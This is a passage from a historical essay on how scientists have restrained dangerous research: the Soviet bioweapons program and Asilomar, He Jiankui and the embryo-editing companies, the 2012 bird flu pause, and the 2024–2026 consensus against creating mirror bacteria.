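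The Soviet state recruited scientists, such as Pasechnik, who had never meant to make weapons. In 1974 the Ministry of Defense offered him his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and permission to hire 400 of the best scientists. The stated aim was basic research that could compete with the West. He learned the laboratory's real purpose only after it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

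Most of the younger recruits also thought they were taking ordinary research jobs, studying how bacteria or viruses cause disease. They found it odd that they were not allowed to talk to scientists in neighboring laboratories. Those who did well learned more in stages. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of access:

1. At first, scientists knew only their own research task.
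2. At the second level, officials told them that they belonged to a secret program, but that it would only defend the country against American biological weapons. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing this.
3. At the third level, they learned that the program was making weapons, and heard about some of them.
4. At the fourth level, they learned about particular weapons and some of the connections between them.

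Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute. By the time scientists learned the truth, they had signed secrecy agreements, and many were living in closed cities that did not appear on maps. They had good pay, access to special shops and holiday resorts, and the prospect of prizes and promotion. Many objected to the work but believed they would face extreme consequences if they quit. They could not go to a newspaper, since censors read everything before publication.

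This arrangement removed nearly everything that had made the recombinant DNA moratorium work. Soviet weapons scientists did not need foreign journals or grants, and colleagues who knew nothing about their weapons work could not shun them for it. Smirnov's biography even lists honors from medical societies in Britain and Canada.

Personal contact between scientists did not help much either. In October 1986 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg led an American delegation to Moscow to discuss how to control biological weapons and build trust. The two sides met at Ovchinnikov's institute, which, according to its current director, was one of five in the Academy of Sciences that the government had chosen to carry out its secret decrees.

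### Soviet scientists at Asilomar

The historian of genetics Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet delegates at Asilomar in 1975 were "affable" and involved in the secret program. In the article, he does not name them or say what they did for the program. The government divided up its secrets so strictly that some delegates may have known far more about it than others.

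The organizers left weapons off the agenda. Cobb thinks the subject seemed closed because governments had just signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, also found that by the early 1970s, progress between the United States and the Soviet Union was easing fears that the technique would be used in weapons.

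Susan Wright, the historian who criticized the later relaxation of the American guidelines, writes in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* that the conference was meant to support a decision already taken, that the National Institutes of Health would develop voluntary safety controls, and that the organizers therefore had to keep out larger questions about military, industrial and medical uses. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives the purpose as reviewing scientific progress and dealing with potential biohazards. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a participant recalled that when veterans of the conference met again in 2000, they agreed that it had succeeded only because the organizers had limited it to safety.

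These explanations are compatible, because people who wanted a narrow agenda could cite the treaty as a reason to leave weapons out. A session on weapons would probably not have stopped a program that the Central Committee had approved more than three years earlier, and any Soviet delegate who knew about it would have had to lie. But the scientists were relying on a treaty when nobody could check whether countries were complying with it.

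Soviet laboratories probably did not break the moratorium, since they were only beginning to learn the new methods in 1974. But the weapons programme later pursued some of the results that the Berg letter had asked scientists worldwide not to seek for the time being, and its managers wanted those results because they were dangerous.

### The claim that America was cheating

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may have believed it.

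In 1971 it was plausible that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons program. It had run a large one until 1969, and from 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive program, they used a double agent to claim that it had continued in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

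Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish," but after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists he concluded that it did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. He may be right, but the Central Committee documents he obtained date from 1986 to 1992, so they cannot show what the committee's members believed in 1971.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. Advocates of the Soviet programme could also say that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, and a tour of the former army laboratories could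 not disprove this.

Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program in the following twenty years. Proper inspections would have shown whether one existed, but they would also have exposed Biopreparat, so the people who spread the suspicion had a strong reason to avoid inspections.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Urals, and drifted over part of the city and several villages. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a weapons facility. The Soviet military closed the plant and moved its work to Kazakhstan.

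The dispute lasted until 1992 because outsiders could not investigate freely. Even Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to help assess the evidence, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union fell, he and his colleagues went to Sverdlovsk and mapped the victims' graves with Russian investigators, as he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. They also traced where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

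By then a defector had revealed much more. Pasechnik escaped to Britain in 1989 and told British and American officials what his laboratory had been doing. The two governments protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990. Biopreparat helped write the official reply, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Ken Alibek, the deputy director who delivered it, later called it "a lie from beginning to end." Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

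American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. In 1987, according to Smithson, he had approved a five-year plan for it worth about a billion dollars. The Politburo had begun discussing in 1986 whether to destroy the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program, but destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The prospect of exposure may have sped up the destruction, but exposure alone did not end the program.

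In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, publicly admitted under American pressure that the program had existed and had broken the treaty. He promised to abolish the program and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, then stalled the negotiations until they ended in 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power, the government went back to saying that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research. Three military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016, according to Zilinskas.

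The military institutes answered to officers who wanted to keep them, but Biopreparat's own sites were converted to civilian work. The United States and the European Union paid for the conversion and in return got enough access to confirm that it was real. Money had attracted many of Biopreparat's scientists to the program, and once the Soviet state could no longer pay, Western funding helped persuade them to leave.

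### Why other governments could give up the weapons

The United States and Britain kept to their renunciation of biological weapons, so restraint does not always fail in state programs. The American decision is especially striking because Nixon made it before there was a treaty and without any promise from Moscow.

He could do this because he thought the country would lose little if the Soviet Union went ahead. In the two-laboratory game described earlier, the side that holds back alone gets the worst result. But the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so holding back alone looked tolerable. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost, because the president's advisers found a Soviet monopoly on it intolerable. Twenty years later, hardly anyone in Washington felt that way about biological weapons.

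Nixon turned out to be mostly right. By 1990 the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for fifteen years, and its biological weapons still could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. They also could not deter anyone, because the government denied having them. But Europe and China were within range, and the United States had not known how large the program was, so it might have learned too late if Soviet scientists had found something decisive.

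Many Soviet commanders also thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. The US government accepted that view after the National Security Council reviewed the question and consulted an outside scientist, among others. In Moscow, however, almost nobody was allowed to join the debate, and a scientist and a general who both needed the program won it. The American case is therefore a poor guide to any technology that governments on both sides expect to be decisive, as many now expect of AI.

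Iraq gave up its biological weapons under international inspection. It had hidden its programme among ordinary laboratories and factories, where many governments believed inspectors could never find it. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found enough evidence to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. Inspection can therefore work even when the equipment has civilian uses, but Iraq let the inspectors in only after losing the war.

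## Editing human embryos: the moratorium calls, He Jiankui and the start-ups

The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept human genetic engineering off the agenda. By 2015 biologists had a cheap tool that could change the genes of a human embryo, and leading scientists agreed that nobody should use it to make a baby yet. One scientist did so anyway in 2018. Since 2025 several companies have set out to do it legally, so the norm has now been tested by both a scientist seeking credit and companies seeking a market.

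### How an edit passes to descendants

Most gene editing in medicine changes somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. The sickle cell treatment Casgevy, which American regulators approved in 2023, edits a patient's blood-forming cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

An embryo begins as a single cell. If a scientist edits that cell, every cell that descends from it carries the new sequence, including those that later make eggs or sperm. Biologists call this germline or heritable editing. Someone with the edit in one of their two copies of a gene has a one in two chance of passing it to each child, while someone with it in both copies passes it to every child.

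The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place, and scientists rely on the cell to repair the cut in the way they want. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the cell may instead insert or delete DNA letters, or lose an entire chromosome. CRISPR may also edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which is known as mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it implants an embryo, so a good result from those cells does not prove that the rest are sound.

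### The 2015 summit and its conditions

In March 2015, amid rumors that a laboratory had already edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals. One group, writing in *Nature*, asked researchers not to edit the DNA of human reproductive cells. The other, in *Science*, discouraged only attempts to make a gene-edited baby, and its members included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped to organize Asilomar. In April Junjiu Huang, a biologist in southern China, reported having edited human embryos. He had used embryos that could not have developed into babies, but MIT Technology Review calls the reaction "instant, visceral, and global".

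That December the American and Chinese academies of sciences and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired the organizing committee, which also included Berg, two Chinese scientists and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing. The committee's statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The committee said clinical use would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that a proposed use was appropriate. It also wanted countries to revisit the question regularly.

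The rule was clear, since a pregnancy is easy to distinguish from laboratory research, but the conditions for lifting it were much vaguer. The committee did not say how safe editing had to be, whose consensus counted, or who would declare that consensus existed. It also encouraged research that would help someone meet the safety condition.

A committee of the US academies went further in early 2017. It concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague", according to *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019). It preferred national regulation and voluntary professional guidelines to an international ban.

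### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui (He is the family name) was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In early 2017 he told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to do it.

He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in the embryos of couples in which the husband had HIV. The clinic could already keep the virus from the embryos by washing the sperm. He wanted to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways.

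GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis* reports that the ethics application for He Jiankui's experiment cited the American academies' report as a justification. But the report's criteria included a serious disease and the absence of reasonable alternatives, and the experiment met neither. He Jiankui took "might be permitted" as permission and ignored the conditions. A flat prohibition would have been harder to cite as a justification, though it might not have stopped him.

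Fame seems to have motivated He Jiankui more than money. The application ranked the experiment alongside in vitro fertilization (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, told Cohen that He Jiankui valued wealth only as a way to bring about change. Still, in August 2017 He Jiankui asked a former biotechnology executive, Steve Lombardi, to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand. Lombardi found several interested investors, but He Jiankui backed out in January 2018. Lombardi supposed that he wanted to attract attention first.

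### The people who knew

Ferrell later counted five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Several objected in private. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, wrote to him that he was "risking the health of the child you are editing" and asked not to hear any more about it. Stephen Quake of Stanford, a former supervisor, says he advised against the experiment, but he replied "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" when he learned of the pregnancy.

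The Stanford legal scholar Henry Greely (2019) names seven academics who had discussed embryo editing with He Jiankui and said nothing in public. All seven say they discouraged him. *Making sense of it all* argues that someone who spoke up early enough might have prevented the pregnancies.

Most of these people worked outside China and had no authority over the experiment. They also had no obvious body to report it to, so *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating one. Scientists widely supported the norm, but their disapproval had no consequences for He Jiankui while they kept it private.

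Local oversight also failed to stop He Jiankui, perhaps because he deceived the people responsible for it. The hospital denies reviewing the study and says that someone forged the signatures on its approval, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Chinese rules barred HIV-positive parents from assisted reproduction, and he probably swapped blood samples to get around them. Many of the IVF staff probably did not know what the study was.

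### Exposure and punishment

The secret study became public in November 2018, when a reporter for MIT Technology Review found it in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. By then a woman had given birth to twin girls with edited genes. About a week earlier, the team had submitted a paper to *Nature*, according to MIT Technology Review, but the journal never published it.

Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling it a major blow to the country's life sciences. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The proceedings also confirmed that a third edited child had been born.

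Other scientists denied He Jiankui the scientific credit he had hoped for, but only a government could imprison him, and both punishments came after the children were born. The punishments may have discouraged others more than they changed him. According to Stein (2025), he has gone "from repentant to defiant" since leaving prison and has vowed to resume work on gene-edited babies.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium

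The twins' birth became public on the eve of a second international summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the experiment irresponsible. It said that the risks were still too great for trials, but that it was time to define a responsible path toward them.

Some scientists thought this was far too permissive. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to make babies. They included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Governments would pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, decided the use was justified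 and established that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue.

Baltimore objected that the word "moratorium" implied firm rules, which would be hard to change as the science advanced. Doudna did not sign either. Later that year she argued that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed to regulate. A pledge also would not have stopped He Jiankui, who had already ignored the existing norm and several Chinese rules.

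Doudna was right that a pledge needs law behind it, but the proposal would still have fixed a weakness of the 2015 statement, which was that a scientist could always claim the safety questions were settled. Anyone can check whether five years have passed. Governments never adopted the plan. In 2020 another report by the American academies and the Royal Society described how a country might allow a few first uses for serious genetic disease. It also said it was "difficult to envision" a way to confirm before implantation that every cell of an embryo had the right edit. The organizers of a third summit, in 2023, said that scientists had still not shown the technique to be safe and effective.

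### The embryo-editing companies

In 2025 entrepreneurs began raising money to do what the summits had advised against. In October Lucas Harrington, who had trained in Doudna's laboratory, announced Preventive, a San Francisco company with about $30 million in funding. This was the largest known investment in the field, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that the company's backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and the family office of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

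Harrington says Preventive will not bring a baby to term until its research shows the technique is safe. The reporter also heard that executives had privately said they had found a couple interested in taking part, which Harrington says is inaccurate. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser.

Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded a competitor, Manhattan Genomics, in New York. When they launched it in August 2025 as the Manhattan Project, they did not disclose its investors or how much it had raised, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026 after a conflict between the founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Origin promises to work only in the United States, under independent ethics review, and to advance only when it meets safety thresholds. It says it is doing only research for now. In September 2026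 it was testing its technology in cells and arguing that it might be time to reconsider the ban on edited babies, as Stein reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

These promises fit the 2015 statement fairly well, because it allowed research and objected only to pregnancies. A company can therefore hire staff, improve its methods and lobby for new laws without breaking the norm. Investors can treat the safety condition as a goal and fund work to meet it.

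The medical market is a weak reason to invest, however. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have a clinic screen their IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing offers something new mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that found probably fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The 2020 report estimated larger numbers elsewhere, with up to 200 couples in India certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

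A company that wanted many customers would have to offer more than this. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with the rare cases but might later include women who produce few embryos. Others want enhancement, the use with the largest potential market. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that curing disease offered no real benefit, and showed a slide reading "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has advertised access to "smart genes". But intelligence depends on a great many genes as well as on a child's surroundings, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much, so companies are further from being able to sell enhancement than any other use.

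### The ten-year moratorium call

In May 2025, before Preventive and Manhattan Genomics had launched, three organizations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the technique is unsafe, medically unnecessary and ethically unsettled. The three organizations wanted to strengthen laws and to deny money, academic rewards, equipment and materials to anyone who went ahead without approval.

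The Alliance's more than 400 members include biotechnology companies, so part of an industry was defending a scientific norm. The members had commercial reasons to do so, since many develop somatic therapies and the statement warned that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. They were also giving up very little, because embryo editing was not their business.

The start-ups did not join. In November 2025 the three organizations responded with ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny recognition to anyone working outside established ethical and legal limits. The request does not cover a company such as Origin, which says it will obey the law, and the journal *Trends in Genetics* published an opinion piece by Tie in September 2026. A month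 earlier, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) had repeated the call for a moratorium, but the call has no legal force, as BioNews notes of the original declaration.

### Law and technique in late 2026

In the United States, a provision in the annual spending law prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. This makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress first passed the measure in December 2015, the same month as the first summit, and has to renew it every year. Manhattan Genomics openly campaigned to change it.

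Other countries have passed permanent laws. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021, in response to He Jiankui. Japan banned it in July 2026, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. The Japanese law allows basic research, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

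A patent holder also restricts embryo editing through its licenses. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, which change DNA without cutting through both strands. Its written licenses forbid using either method to modify the human germline. Nonprofit and government laboratories don't need a written license for their own research, but a company that wanted to sell embryo editing probably would.

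Meanwhile, the technique is improving. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used base editing on single-cell human embryos and followed them for six or seven days. In some experiments every edit succeeded and the embryos seemed to develop normally, but others produced unpredictable changes, and AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that the method is not safe for clinical use. The work also helped explain the earlier failures. Early embryos repair damage to one DNA strand well but repair cuts through both strands much less reliably, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

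Egli asked for a public debate about the uses of such work (Zimmer, 2026). Some experts worry that the work will encourage companies before anyone understands the technique well enough (CRISPR Medicine News, *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, 2026).

### Why there have been so few births

The three children from He Jiankui's experiment are the only people known to have been born from edited embryos. There could be others, since a clinic whose client wanted privacy would have no reason to publish, and dozens of people kept the first pregnancy quiet for months. But many laboratories could attempt the technique, so eight years with no further known case is still a good record.

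Technical difficulty explains part of this restraint. But He Jiankui went ahead even though some of his edits differed from the natural mutation he hoped to imitate. A company has more reason to wait, because a sick child born from an edited embryo could ruin the business.

National law seems to matter most to the companies. Preventive's reported interest in the Emirates suggests that the American ban obstructs it, and that scientific disapproval alone might not stop it from going ahead elsewhere. Law also seems to have helped restrain Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who announced in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos. He said he would seek official approval, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed.

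A separate US federal provision forbids spending public money on research with human embryos, which has probably slowed academic work. But it also means that the National Institutes of Health has no embryo-editing grants to withdraw, whereas in the 1970s it could punish almost any academic who broke the recombinant DNA guidelines. Private investors now fund some of this research, and they may want a product from it.

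The norm's effect is the hardest to isolate. It probably had the most influence on academics and fertility doctors, who need the good opinion of colleagues and saw what happened to He Jiankui. It also gave legislators a position that most experts already supported. But the scientists who upheld it mostly had little to gain from breaking it, and $30 million is tiny compared with what investors have put into AI. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a norm would fare if breaking it were worth billions.

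Scientists could refuse He Jiankui the recognition he wanted, but a company doesn't need prizes or a paper in *Nature* if it has customers and a country that will let it operate. It can also wait for years while it funds safety research and lobbies to change the law. But a company that wants many customers has to advertise, so a government that wants to stop it can easily find it.

If such a company shows that its method is safe, only the second condition of 2015, broad societal consensus, will remain. Armstrong has already cited Pew polling that seems to show public support, and Berry has cited a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But in the same survey, majorities in 16 of those countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

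## Bird flu and mirror bacteria: pauses with little money at stake

Investors in embryo-editing companies hope to profit from something scientists agreed not to do, but two other restraints in biology faced almost no commercial pressure. In 2012 influenza researchers paused experiments that made bird flu more contagious, and since 2024 most biologists in the field have agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The flu researchers resumed their experiments after a year. The agreement on mirror bacteria still holds, though nobody yet knows how to make them.

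### The bird flu pause of 2012

By early 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and what warning signs to look for in nature. Critics feared that one of these viruses would escape, or that someone would copy the work to do harm.

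NIH had funded both teams, but the dispute began only when their papers reached the journals. On December 20, 2011, the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

A month later the field's leading researchers announced a 60-day pause. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) had 39 signatories, including Hualan Chen, a prominent Chinese flu researcher. The signatories promised not to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or to experiment with the ones they already had. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, named only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, that of recombinant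 DNA work.

The biologists of 1974 had stopped because they did not know how dangerous their experiments were, but the flu researchers were much more confident. *Nature*'s announcement, reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), mentions a "perceived fear" of escape and says that the benefits of the research needed explaining. The signatories paused to give governments time to decide on rules and themselves time to win people over.

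The researchers also gave up fairly little, because the most important experiments were finished. The government's advisers changed their minds after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full, Kawaoka's in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. The two teams got credit for their discoveries during the pause. Since so many of their rivals had signed, they had little reason to fear that someone else would get the next result first.

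Sixty days was too short for governments to settle how such work should be done. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) pointed out in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that national authorities had reached different conclusions about containment. Dutch advisers still thought an enhanced version of the second-highest level was adequate for Fouchier's laboratory. Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. The pause might never have ended if the researchers had waited for every country to agree.

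Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they declared that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Researchers in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, still had to wait for American rules. Laboratories in countries that had settled their rules could start their next experiments while American competitors waited. Once the first country was ready, its scientists risked losing credit for being first if they kept waiting for the others.

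No one is known to have broken the pause. But it did not lead its signatories to give up this work permanently, and they had never said it would. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, a different bird flu virus that had begun infecting people in China.

### American funding rules since 2014

The next pause came from the government. In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents, including one in which workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause at first affected about 20 NIH projects, but NIH later let roughly half continue.

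NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a panel at its parent department had to review any proposed research likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The panel considered only a handful of projects, and by 2019 it had cleared work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. It met in private, and critics objected that outsiders could not see its reasoning.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, suspects that some researchers kept working during the funding pause. In Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, she recalls that many papers appeared as soon as the pause ended. That is weak evidence of cheating, since NIH had exempted many projects and the pause did not bind anyone with other funding.

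In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a broader policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. Many of Trump's officials believed that this kind of research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which scientists still dispute. The order cut off federal money for dangerous pathogen research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That summer NIH suspended dozens of studies. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy, so scientists still didn't know what research they would be allowed to do.

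The flu researchers' voluntary pause lasted a year, while NIH and the White House could stop projects indefinitely. Almost all of this research depends on public money, which gives funders great power over it. But a funder's rules can change suddenly when the government changes, and they apply only to research it funds.

### How biologists turned against mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known living things use right-handed DNA and build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

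By itself, a mirror bacterium should work like any other, but the danger comes from how it would interact with other life. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it would spread around the world and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

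Biologists were enthusiastic about the idea at first. In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The foundation gave about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Chinese and German public funders also supported mirror biology. Glass says nobody at the 2019 meeting specialized in immunology or infectious disease.

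The doubts came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, began funding research on biological threats, including mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. Adamala joined a group that tried to disprove the danger, and became convinced it was real.

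In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. They argued that built-in safeguards would not be enough, because someone could later remove them, and that the benefits looked small, since chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a living cell. They asked funders to refuse to support attempts to make mirror bacteria, and suggested controls on a few of the last steps, such as building a complete mirror genome. They did not ask for new limits on making mirror molecules for other purposes.

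### Meetings, funders and governments, 2025 and 2026

Known work on creating mirror life soon stopped. In spring 2025, two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still attempting it. Nearly 100 people had signed an appeal against it after a meeting at Asilomar that February, and further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the warning and supported its main findings. The review's independence matters because Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps fund the organization that runs much of the campaign.

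The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects open to misuse (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but UNESCO cannot impose one. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress in the field could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people could attempt it (BBC Science Focus).

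Chinese scientists have been on both sides. Several signed the warning, including Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, and the university publicized it. The best-known critic, Ting Zhu, also works in China. The Chinese government does not seem to have stated a position, and Glass says the campaigners have spoken to it only indirectly.

By November 2026 there was no binding international ban on creating mirror bacteria, and nobody had created one. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Since nobody has yet been able to break the agreement, it has never been tested the way the agreement on edited babies was when He Jiankui broke it.

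### What the critics fear losing

Zhu's laboratory has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins much faster than chemists can. Mirror proteins resist breakdown in the body, so drugs made from them could last longer. Mirror DNA might also store data for a very long time, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic. Zhu (2025) argues that funding restrictions now would be premature and might deprive patients of new treatments.

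Zhu still accepts that nobody should make organisms that endanger people or the environment. He proposes waiting until someone has built an ordinary living cell from its parts, which nobody has done yet. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to write rules then.

But the scientists behind the warning expect that once researchers can build that first ordinary cell from synthetic parts, they could build a mirror bacterium the same way if they had the mirror parts. By then, laboratories might have many of those parts, and companies might be selling drugs made with mirror ribosomes. Regulators would be shutting down an established business instead of asking a few laboratories to change their plans.

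Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous, because he thinks they would struggle to find food and compete with natural bacteria. Other critics note that some sugars on the surface of ordinary germs already come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems can recognize them. These objections could well be right, and researchers can test some of them on mirror molecules without making a bacterium. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

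Ellington also worries about the precedent. If scientists give up a line of research about 25 years before it could do any harm, he asks, "What else are we preventing?" Alexander Titus, who serves on a US commission on biotechnology, thinks the alarm distracts people from biological threats that already exist.

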